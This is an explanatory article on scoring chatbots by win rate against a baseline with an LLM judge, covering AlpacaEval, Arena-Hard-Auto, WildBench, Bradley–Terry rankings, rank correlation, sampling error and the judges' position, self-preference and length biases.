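# Scoring chatbots by win rate against a baseline with an LLM judge

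## How a chatbot is scored against a baseline

Chatbots are large language models that answer users' messages, and developers often use an automated benchmark to test whether one version answers better than another. They send the chatbot a fixed set of prompts and pair each answer with the one that a fixed model, the baseline, gave to the same prompt. Another language model, the judge, reads the prompt and both answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. The chatbot's win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the judge picks its answer, with a tie counting as half a win. A win rate of 50% means the judge favours neither the chatbot nor the baseline overall.

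The two best-known benchmarks of this kind are AlpacaEval, released by Stanford University in 2023, and Arena-Hard-Auto, released by a group at UC Berkeley in 2024. Their scores mean little without their baselines. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, with a win rate of 29.0% on AlpacaEval, where the baseline was GPT-4 Turbo. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the same model at 60.4% on Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses different prompts and had an older GPT-4 from March 2023 as its baseline. That older GPT-4 had a win rate of only 22.1% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

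### Why a judge, and why one baseline

A multiple-choice test needs no judge, because a program can compare the letter the model picked with the letter in the key. But chatbot users mostly ask for things other than multiple-choice answers. One prompt in the copy of Arena-Hard-Auto on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, is a request for a C# function that merges two Word documents, keeping the header, footer and first two pages of one and the page contents and glossary of the other. Thousands of programs would satisfy that request, too many to list in a key, and some would be more readable or more robust than others.

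Older metrics such as BERTScore measure how close an answer comes to a reference answer written in advance. Dubois and colleagues point out that it is hard to collect references diverse enough to cover every valid answer. Wei-Lin Chiang, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues argue in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that for many complex tasks, establishing a definitive ground truth is difficult and sometimes impossible. People can still say which of two answers they prefer, but collecting their votes takes time and money. Developers accept a language model as a stand-in for human raters because it costs little. Li and colleagues put the cost of scoring one model on Arena-Hard-Auto at $20 in 2024.

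If the judge compares every pair among M models, each prompt requires M(M − 1)/2 comparisons, whereas comparing each model with a single baseline requires M. The AlpacaEval leaderboard held more than 120 models in early 2024, on 805 prompts. For 120 models, comparing every pair would take 7,140 comparisons per prompt, or about 5.7 million verdicts in total, while the baseline design takes 96,600. The saving is largest when a developer adds a new model, which requires only 805 verdicts and doesn't change the other models' win rates. The drawback is that most of the models are never compared directly with each other, so their ranking depends on how each performed against the baseline.

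The design took shape in 2023. In March, the developers of Vicuna, an open chatbot, had GPT-4 grade Vicuna's answers to 80 questions alongside those of other chatbots, and announced that Vicuna had reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In May, AlpacaFarm, a Stanford toolkit for simulating human feedback, used language models in place of paid annotators and reported each system's win rate against one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. AlpacaEval grew out of that work. MT-Bench, released in June, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and the judge usually grades each answer by itself on a scale of 1 to 10.

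Grades like MT-Bench's tend to bunch together. In April 2024, Li and colleagues measured what share of the pairs among 20 models each benchmark could separate, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, AlpacaEval 83.2% and Arena-Hard-Auto 87.4%. MT-Bench also has fewer and easier prompts, so the use of a baseline cannot account for all of the difference.

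### One prompt from start to finish

Li and colleagues print one comparison in full, in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo respond to a request for a melody in the style of a folk tune, written in ABC notation, which represents music as letters and numbers. GPT-4 gives only a 16-bar tune in G major. GPT-3.5 Turbo gives a tune in C major, with a line of introduction and a friendly closing remark. We can treat GPT-4 as the baseline and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the model under test.

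The benchmark's software pastes the prompt and the two tunes into a template, with GPT-4 as "assistant A" and GPT-3.5 Turbo as "assistant B". The judge does not get the models' names. The template instructs the judge to write its own answer first, then compare both answers with it and correct any mistakes it finds. The judge then considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, weighs creativity and novelty where the prompt calls for them, and looks for missing important information. It must end with one of five labels: A significantly better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, or B significantly better.

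In this case the judge wrote its own tune in D major, praised the two-part form of GPT-4's melody, called GPT-3.5 Turbo's more basic, and chose "A slightly better". It also wrote that neither answer contained a significant mistake, but both do. The header of each tune specifies four beats to the bar, while GPT-4's bars have two and GPT-3.5 Turbo's have three. The judge's oversight doesn't affect the rest of the procedure, because the scoring program reads only the label.

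The software then swaps the two answers, so that GPT-3.5 Turbo's comes first, and asks the judge again. If the judge calls a tie this time, the model under test has one slight loss, worth 0, and one tie, worth 0.5, which average to 0.25 for this prompt. Over 500 prompts, each model receives 1,000 verdicts.

Arena-Hard-Auto averages the verdicts into a win rate but gives strong preferences extra weight, so its score is not the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the model. Yorke (2026) explains in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, a study of the benchmark's judge, that a "significantly better" verdict counts as three wins, a "slightly better" verdict as one win and a tie as half a win. If a model gets two slight wins and one heavy loss, the judge preferred its answer two times out of three, but the benchmark counts two wins and three losses, which makes a win rate of 40%. Li and colleagues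 defend the weighting by arguing that it penalises large losses and so spreads out the models' scores.

### The protocols of AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench

The benchmarks differ in almost every setting of this procedure, including what form a verdict takes.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Usual judge | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | One answer or the other |
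| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | A probability |
| Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Five grades, in both orders |
| Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0, hard prompts | 500 | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1 | Five grades, in both orders |
| Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0, creative writing | 250 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 together | Five grades, in both orders |
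| WildBench, pairwise part | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B Chat | GPT-4 Turbo at its release | Five grades |

**AlpacaEval.** The 805 instructions resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, a small Stanford chatbot. AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca and AlpacaFarm and later became a public leaderboard. Version 1 used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022, as the baseline. Version 2 switched to GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge.

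The judge sees each pair of answers once, in a random order, and writes no reasoning. The software asks it to name the better answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word) and records the probability it assigned to each of the two names. If the judge assigns 0.7 to the tested model's answer, the model receives 0.7 of a win, whereas in version 1 it would have received a full win. The win rate is 100 times the average of these probabilities. Dubois and colleagues note that, as a result, swapping the tested model and the baseline turns a win rate of 30% into 70%, and the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself. Since 2024 the leaderboard has also included a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what a model would score if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

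The prompts in Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 come from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. Li and colleagues built an automatic pipeline, BenchBuilder, to find prompts hard enough to tell strong models apart. They started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. A topic model sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each prompt from 0 to 7, with one point each for specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.

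In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), a post by LMSYS, which then ran the site, "hello" gets no points and "what is cake" gets one, for real-world application. Li and colleagues reproduce a prompt that gets all seven points, a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video.

The pipeline discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics whose mean score was below 5. It then picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and drew two prompts from each. Arena's description of the benchmark gives the topic cut-off as 6, which would exclude some topics that a cut-off of 5 allows, such as the one containing the face-counting request, which has a mean of 5.5.

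In one of several checks on the scores, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's labels for 200 prompts agreed with the majority vote of three other models 85.6% of the time. This suggests that language models label prompts similarly, but it is only indirect evidence that the prompts are hard. In a more telling check, stronger models such as GPT-4 beat weaker ones such as Llama 2 70B Chat by clearer margins on prompts with higher scores.

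Li and colleagues also compared the 500 chosen prompts with two random samples of 500 from the site. The chosen prompts ranked 20 models much as human voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.73 for the random samples. They separated 81% of model pairs, compared with 75% and 76%. This smaller gain is a little surprising, because the filter was meant to find prompts that distinguish between models. Li and colleagues concede that their seven qualities may tilt the set towards technical subjects.

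Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0, the 2025 version, has 500 new hard prompts (253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, by Yorke's count) and 250 on creative writing. For the hard prompts, the baseline is o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. For creative writing, it is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the documentation, the official configuration for the hard prompts uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge with style control (a statistical adjustment for length and markdown formatting). The documentation also offers GPT-4.1 as a judge for people who use OpenAI's interface, and GPT-4.1 is the default in the code that Yorke ran. Two teams can therefore follow the instructions and report "Arena-Hard v2.0" scores from different judges.

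**WildBench.** Bill Yuchen Lin, Yuntian Deng and colleagues released this benchmark in 2024. Its 1,024 tasks come from logs of real conversations, some of them several turns long. In the pairwise part, the judge compares the tested model with three baselines of different strength instead of a single one, using a checklist of questions for each task. The tested model gets 1 point for a much better answer, 0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, -0.5 for a slightly worse one and -1 for a much worse one. The main score is the mean over the three baselines.

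Using several baselines makes it easier to measure improvement in a weak model. Such a model loses to GPT-4 Turbo on nearly every prompt, so its win rate there barely changes when it improves, but it can win more often against Llama 2 70B Chat. WildBench also has a second score, for which the judge grades each answer without a baseline. A developer who cites "WildBench" may mean either score. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training reward models, uses the second, with GPT-4o as the default judge.

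Some researchers now run the prompts of several benchmarks through software of their own. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, put AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench behind one interface, with judges that the user can exchange, and in doing so introduced another form of verdict. Their judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the software converts the difference d between the two scores into a probability of winning:

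1 / (1 + e^(−0.3d))

For example, scores of 8 and 6 become a probability of 0.65. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that the results can't be compared directly with the benchmarks' published leaderboards, even though the prompts are the same.

### Chatbot Arena and the Bradley–Terry model

Researchers most often check automated benchmarks against the ranking from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), which also supplied the prompts for Arena-Hard-Auto. A visitor types a prompt and two models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one of them or calls a tie, and learns the models' names only afterwards. Dubois and colleagues treat the resulting ranking as a "silver standard" because it is the largest public evaluation by people, but visitors may reward surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

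The site has no baseline. Each model faces many opponents, and the mix differs from model to model. A raw win rate would be too high for a model that happened to draw weak opponents, so the ranking has to account for the opponents' strength.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, does this with one number per contestant, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

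P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two chatbots of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 in strength raises the stronger chatbot's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The formula uses only the difference in strength, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. This prediction rests on an assumption about preferences that may not hold in practice.

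A program estimates the strengths by finding the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. In practice, this is a logistic regression with one variable per model. For each vote, the variable is 1 for the model in first position, −1 for the model in second position and 0 for all others.

Arena publishes the strengths on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. The votes determine only the differences between scores, so someone has to choose the zero point. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* holds Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model from 2023, at 1114 points every time the ranking is recomputed, so that scores from different months share a scale. The open-source package that the site now uses, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, also reweights the data to treat models with fewer votes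 fairly.

Li and colleagues also fit the Bradley–Terry model to Arena-Hard-Auto's verdicts, though in its plain form it adds little to the win rate. Every verdict involves the baseline, so a model's strength affects only the predictions for its own comparisons with the baseline. The strength that makes w wins out of n most probable therefore predicts a win rate of exactly w/n. A model with 60% of the weighted wins gets a strength of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 above the baseline, which the formula converts back to 60%.

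The fit starts to matter when the software adds style terms, because all the models share those terms and each model's score then depends on which other models are in the data. *RLBFF* re-ran the official v2.0 script on the verdicts available locally and obtained 50.1 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 58.0 on the leaderboard. Without the style terms, the score was 48.0 in every environment.

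Li and colleagues compute confidence intervals with the bootstrap. They redraw the verdicts at random, with replacement, 100 times and recompute all the scores each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led their 2024 leaderboard with 79.3%, and its interval ran from 2.1 points below that to 2.0 above. GPT-4-0314 is the baseline, so its score is 50.0% by definition and its interval has zero width.

### Rank correlation

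Researchers usually check whether a benchmark agrees with Arena's voters by comparing the order of the models in the two rankings. The two common statistics for this both equal 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are exactly reversed, and 0 means no relation.

Spearman's correlation uses the distance between a model's two ranks. Square that distance for each of the n models and call the sum of the squares D. The correlation, when no models tie, is

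1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's correlation compares two rankings of n models pair by pair. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2.

Suppose a benchmark ranks four models W, X, Y, Z, and voters rank them X, W, Y, Z. W and X are each off by one place, so D, the sum of squared rank differences, is 2 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Both correlations would be the same whether voters could barely tell W and X apart, which would make the swap harmless, or strongly preferred X, which would make it a serious error.

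Kendall correlations are usually lower than Spearman correlations, which matters when a paper reports only one of them. In the April 2024 comparison with Arena, Li and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.93 and a Kendall correlation of 0.80 for Arena-Hard-Auto. With 20 models, a Kendall correlation of 0.80 means that about 19 of the 190 pairs were in the wrong order, which is perhaps more than a reader would guess from 0.93.

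The choice of models matters too. With 20 newer models that lie closer together, Lushtaku and colleagues (2026) found Spearman values between 0.67 and 0.78 for the general-purpose judges they tried. The intervals were very wide, with the one around 0.78 running from 0.47 to 0.92.

### Position bias and self-preference

A judge has position bias if it tends to favour an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. In the folk tune example, if the judge had chosen "A slightly better" again after the swap, it would have preferred GPT-4's tune in one order and GPT-3.5 Turbo's in the other, and the two verdicts would have cancelled to an even result. Arena-Hard-Auto runs both orders for this reason. AlpacaEval runs one order, chosen at random, which requires half as many judgments. A single AlpacaEval verdict may therefore carry the full bias, which evens out only in the average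 over 805 prompts.

Neither remedy restores the verdicts an unbiased judge would give. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of the prompts and decides properly on the rest, a model that deserves to win 80% of the time gets a win rate of 0.8 × 80% plus 0.2 × 50%, or 74%. The bias no longer helps either side, but it pulls every score towards 50%, which makes models look more alike than they are.

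Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong judge may rank its own model family highly simply because those models are good. Only a measure of quality independent of the judge can show whether it has overrated them.

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's rankings of chatbots with those of Arena's voters. GPT-4 Turbo ranked three of five OpenAI models one place higher than the voters did, and three of four Claude models one or two places lower. In AlpacaEval 2, one of the two answers GPT-4 Turbo compares is always its own. Self-preference there would lower every other model's win rate, but it would change their order only to the extent that some of them write more like GPT-4 Turbo than others do.

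A larger discrepancy appeared with Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0. *RLBFF* reports that when GPT-4.1 is the judge, the top seven models are all from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini. On 10 September 2025, Arena's voters had Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1st place and GPT-4.1 mini in 34th. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, it ranked two OpenAI models above itself. *RLBFF* attributes GPT-4.1's ranking to severe self-preference and takes this to be why the official configuration uses Gemini. Self-preference probably explains most of the gap. However, the benchmark's hard prompts are all coding and mathematics, while visitors to Arena ask about everything, so part of the gap could be due to OpenAI's models being better at coding and mathematics than their general standing suggests.

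## What the arithmetic of a win rate allows one to conclude

Readers of a leaderboard usually want to know which of two models is better and by how much. To infer this from each model's win rate against the baseline, they need an assumption about how those win rates relate to preferences between the two models, and enough prompts to rule out chance.

### From two win rates to a head-to-head rate

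The Bradley–Terry model provides the usual assumption. Suppose model A has a win rate of 80% against the baseline and model B has 60%. A's odds of beating the baseline are 80 to 20, or 4, and B's are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Under Bradley–Terry, A's odds of beating B are the ratio of these two numbers, about 2.67, which amounts to a 73% chance of winning. For any two win rates a and b, the formula is

P(A beats B) = a(1 − b) / (a(1 − b) + b(1 − a))

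If A's results are independent of B's, A beats the baseline and B loses to it on a(1 − b) of the prompts, here 32%. The reverse happens on b(1 − a) of the prompts, here 12%. So A does better on 32 of every 44 prompts where their results differ, which is again 73%.

The same two-point gap in win rate can stand for a small or a large difference, depending on where it lies on the scale.

| Win rates against the baseline | Implied head-to-head rate | Gap on the Elo scale |
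|---|---|---|
| 52% and 50% | 52% | 14 |
| 60% and 50% | 60% | 70 |
| 80% and 60% | 73% | 170 |
| 97% and 95% | 63% | 92 |
| 99% and 97% | 75% | 194 |

Win rates compress differences near 0% and 100%. Suppose a new version of a chatbot beats the old one 60% of the time. If the old version won 50% of the time against the baseline, the new one wins 60%. If the old version won 95%, the new one wins only 96.6%, and if it won 5%, the new one wins 7.3%.

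These conversions treat a win rate as a frequency of winning, so they don't strictly apply to Arena-Hard-Auto's weighted scores.

A leaderboard's own win rates can't show whether the Bradley–Terry assumption is right. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that n contestants have n(n − 1)/2 head-to-head rates, all of which the model derives from n − 1 free parameters. For 20 chatbots, including the baseline, that means 190 rates and 19 parameters. The benchmark measures only 19 of those rates, one for each chatbot other than the baseline. Bradley–Terry can match any 19 such rates between 0% and 100%, and the benchmark has no data to check the other 171 rates it predicts.

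### Transitivity

A ranking requires weaker assumptions than the full Bradley–Terry formula. Preferences are transitive if a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics, defines three versions of transitivity for win rates. Each sets a minimum for how often A beats C when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time.

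- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the lower of the other two rates.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of the two.

A ranking comes out the same with every baseline only if the win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as they do under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. These win rates put the models in the order A, B, C, and they satisfy both weak and moderate stochastic transitivity. But if C is the baseline, B scores 80% and A scores 60%, so the leaderboard puts B first.

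Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, define strong transitivity: if A ranks above B, then A does at least as well as B against every opponent. Where this holds, changing the baseline can reverse the order of two models only through sampling error, even if the Bradley–Terry formula gets the size of the differences wrong. They cite older experiments on choice in which formulas of the Bradley–Terry type fitted poorly, while strong transitivity usually held. Strong transitivity is less safe to assume when the judge is a language model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that AlpacaEval's ranking changed with the baseline.

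### How a consistent judge can reverse a ranking

A judge can be consistent on every prompt and still violate strong transitivity overall, because models have more than one skill. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with cars, which buyers compare on both fuel economy and comfort.

Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for prose, and the judge always picks the higher-quality answer. Model A's answers have quality 3 on code and 1 on prose, while Model B's have quality 2 on both.

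| Baseline | Coding prompts | Writing prompts | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 2.5 on both | A wins, B loses | Both lose | 50% | 0% |
| Quality 1.5 on both | Both win | A loses, B wins | 50% | 100% |

In a direct comparison, A and B would tie at 50%, with A winning every coding prompt and B every writing prompt. But A leads by 50 points when both are scored against the strong baseline, and B leads by 50 when they are scored against the weak one. The rankings differ because only excellent answers beat the strong baseline, while even mediocre answers beat the weak one. Adding more prompts of the same kinds would make each ranking look more certain but would not reduce the disagreement between them.

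The example is extreme because its judge's verdicts never vary. If the qualities are Bradley–Terry strengths, with separate sets for coding and writing, A scores 40.2% and B 37.8% against the stronger baseline. Against the weaker one, A scores 59.8% and B 62.2%. The order still reverses, but the gap shrinks to 2.4 points. Fang and colleagues describe this kind of model as a mixture, in which the head-to-head rate is a weighted average over several sets of strengths.

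With three kinds of prompt, a consistent judge can produce a cycle. Suppose models A, B and C have qualities of 3, 2 and 1 on coding, 1, 3 and 2 on writing, and 2, 1 and 3 on mathematics. If the three kinds are equally common, A beats B on two-thirds of the prompts, B beats C on two-thirds, and C beats A on two-thirds. As Fang and colleagues note for rock–paper–scissors, no set of strengths can reproduce such preferences.

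Suppose we assume only that the judge is consistent on each prompt, and again take win rates of 80% for A and 60% for B. A must be better than B wherever A beats the baseline and B loses to it, which happens on at least 20% of the prompts. Where both beat the baseline or both lose to it, either answer could be better. A's head-to-head win rate against B could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The additional assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model narrow this range to 73%.

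### Informative prompts

If two models both beat the baseline on a prompt, or both lose to it, the prompt affects their win rates equally and doesn't help distinguish them. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline.

Suppose every verdict is a plain win or loss, and k of M models beat the baseline on some prompt. The prompt separates each of the k winners from each of the M − k losers, so it is informative for k(M − k) of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs. The numbers for 20 models, which form 190 pairs, are as follows.

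| Models that beat the baseline | Pairs separated | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 19 | 19 | 10% |
| 2 or 18 | 36 | 19% |
| 5 or 15 | 75 | 39% |
| 10 | 100 | 53% |

A very strong baseline beats almost every model on most prompts, which keeps k near 0, and a very weak one keeps k near M. In both cases, most of the judge's verdicts separate few models. A baseline does best when half the models beat it, but the share of model pairs it separates is still only M/(2(M − 1)), which falls towards 50% as the pool grows. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give 50% as the upper bound, assuming that preferences are transitive. The count above doesn't need that assumption, though it allows slightly more than 50% for a small pool.

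The measured share of informative prompts can be higher because the judge can give more than two verdicts. If one model slightly beats the baseline on an Arena-Hard-Auto prompt and another significantly beats it, the prompt is informative for that pair even though both won. If the models in a large pool were spread evenly over the possible verdicts, about half of the pairs would get different verdicts when there are two options, about two-thirds when there are three, and about four-fifths when there are five. The baselines that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried on Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0 had shares between 45% and 61%.

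A direct comparison of A with B avoids this loss, since every prompt without a tie counts towards the result. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that comparing three models directly with one another takes three verdicts per prompt, the same number as comparing each with an outside baseline.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set that its makers could have used. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. For n independent verdicts, each a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p is

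√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 verdicts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a measured win rate of 50% is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 45.6% to 54.4%. For AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.8 points. It is probably somewhat less, because AlpacaEval averages probabilities, which vary less than plain wins and losses.

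However, verdicts are often not independent. Arena-Hard-Auto's second verdict on each prompt adds much less information than a new prompt would. The prompts in v0.1 are also related, because each shares its topic with one other. If a model always won or lost both prompts on a topic, the benchmark would effectively have 250 prompts and a standard error of 3.2 points. Miller found that on one reading-comprehension test, where many questions share a passage, accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error.

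In 2024, Li and colleagues reported a win rate of 79.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an interval of about 2 points each way. The formula gives 3.5 points each way for 500 independent wins and losses at that win rate. Their interval is probably narrower partly because their bootstrap resamples individual verdicts, which treats the two verdicts on each prompt as independent.

The error in the gap between two models is usually larger than the error in either score. If the models' results are independent and both are near 50%, the standard error of the gap is 2.2 × √2, or 3.2 points, and the gap has to exceed 6.2 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. But both models answer the same prompts, and a paired analysis can take advantage of this by working with the difference between their verdicts on each prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the variance of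 that difference for plain wins and losses as

q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²

where q_A is the share of prompts on which only A wins and q_B the share on which only B wins. If the two models differ on half the prompts, the standard error is about 3.2 points again. If they differ on only a quarter, it falls to 2.2, and a gap of 4.4 points is enough.

A leaderboard with one error bar per model doesn't show the error in the gap between two models. That error can be much smaller than the error in either score, as in Wang's example of two models that resemble each other but differ greatly from the baseline. If each interval extends 4.4 points either way, readers who wait until two intervals no longer overlap are requiring a gap of 8.8 points. Li and colleagues used this rule, which is strict if the intervals are wide enough, to count the pairs of models that each benchmark could separate.

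The difference between adjacent models on a leaderboard is often not statistically significant, even with a suitable test. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such tests, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent ranks were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

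The sign test is a simple way to check whether A really does better than B against the baseline. It uses only the informative prompts. Let W be the number on which A has the better verdict and L the number on which B does. If the models are equally good, each informative prompt is like the toss of a fair coin, and for large samples the test statistic is

z = (W − L) / √(W + L)

Chance alone produces a z above 1.645 only 5% of the time. This threshold is for a one-sided test, in which the researcher decides beforehand to test only whether A is better. If A leads by 110 to 90, z is 1.41 and the lead could easily be luck. If A leads by 220 to 180, the split is still 55–45, but z is 2.0, which is above the threshold.

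Compression also makes improvements harder to detect with this test. Suppose the new chatbot version beats the old one 60% of the time and their results against the baseline are independent. If the old version's win rate is 50%, about 250 of 500 prompts are informative and the expected z is 3.2. If it is 95%, only about 40 are informative and the expected z drops to 1.3, so the benchmark would probably miss the same improvement.

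Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that the one-sided test needs 617 informative prompts to detect a true 55–45 split 80% of the time. With 271, a result of exactly 55–45 would just reach the threshold, but actual results vary, and about half would fall short. Getting 617 informative prompts takes 1,012 prompts in total at the highest share of informative prompts they measured, 61%, and 1,372 at the lowest, 45%. Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0 has 750 prompts, including the creative-writing ones.

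Near the middle of the scale, a 55–45 split corresponds to a gap of about five points in plain win rate, such as 52.5% against 47.5%. By the same calculation, a test with 750 prompts would detect this difference 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the baseline, and one with only the 500 hard prompts would detect it 44% to 54% of the time. Larger differences need far fewer prompts. A 60–40 split needs 153 informative prompts, or 251 to 341 in total.

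These totals are approximate. Don-Yehiya and colleagues divide by a share of informative prompts averaged over all pairs of models, but the share for a particular pair may be higher or lower. They also use a one-sided test, which suits a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one. On a leaderboard, where either model might be ahead, a two-sided test at the same 5% level would need about 783 informative prompts instead of 617.

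Graded verdicts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In Miller's example, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time with a two-sided test. Miller assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. If each verdict is simply a win or a loss, and the two models' verdicts differ on half the prompts, the same formula gives about 4,400. A judge that reports probabilities, as AlpacaEval's does, could bring the number closer to 969, but only if many of its probabilities are well away from 0 and 1.

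Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on Arena-Hard-Auto's five grades. They number the grades from −2 for a clear loss to 2 for a clear win, so models A and B can differ by as much as 4 on one prompt. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, and compares the total of the ranks in A's favour with the total in B's. A prompt on which A clearly beats the baseline and B clearly loses to it therefore counts for more than one on which A wins slightly and B ties.

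The Wilcoxon test needed 930 prompts to detect an edge of about 5% in 80% of trials, based on random samples of increasing size drawn from the verdicts on real pairs of models. The sign test needed 1,143 at the same average share of informative prompts, 54%. The Wilcoxon figure is almost a fifth lower but still exceeds the 750 prompts available. The Wilcoxon test also makes stronger assumptions, including that the differences are spread symmetrically around their centre.

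A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, so developers could also collect several answers from each model to the same prompt and average the verdicts. Wang found that on tests with right and wrong answers, this variation usually adds more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so averaging can make the comparison considerably more precise without new questions. Wang's data include no benchmarks with a judge, where the gain might be smaller because averaging wouldn't remove the judge's consistent biases.

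## Experiments on answer length and formatting

Adding prompts doesn't average out a judge's bias toward long answers, because the bias affects every prompt. To measure it, researchers tell one chatbot to write more or less than usual and score each version as if it were a separate model.

### Concise and detailed answers on AlpacaEval

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues tested how asking for longer or shorter answers changed the win rates of six models. Each model answered AlpacaEval's 805 prompts three times: once as usual, once with the instruction "Answer with as much detail as possible", and once with an instruction to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and its usual answers were the baseline. Each cell in the table below gives the raw win rate, then the length-controlled one.

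| Model | Concise | Usual | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 15.8% | 9.2% → 19.3% | 12.8% → 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% → 4.5% | 2.6% → 5.9% | 2.9% → 6.8% |

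A one-sentence instruction could lower GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 50% to 22.9% or raise it to 64.3%. It could also change how models ranked. Claude 2.1 scored 2.6 points below Mixtral when both answered as usual, but 6.1 points above Mixtral's usual score when given the detail instruction.

Length control narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The normalised standard deviation across the three versions, which Dubois and colleagues use to measure sensitivity to the instructions, fell from 25% to 10%.

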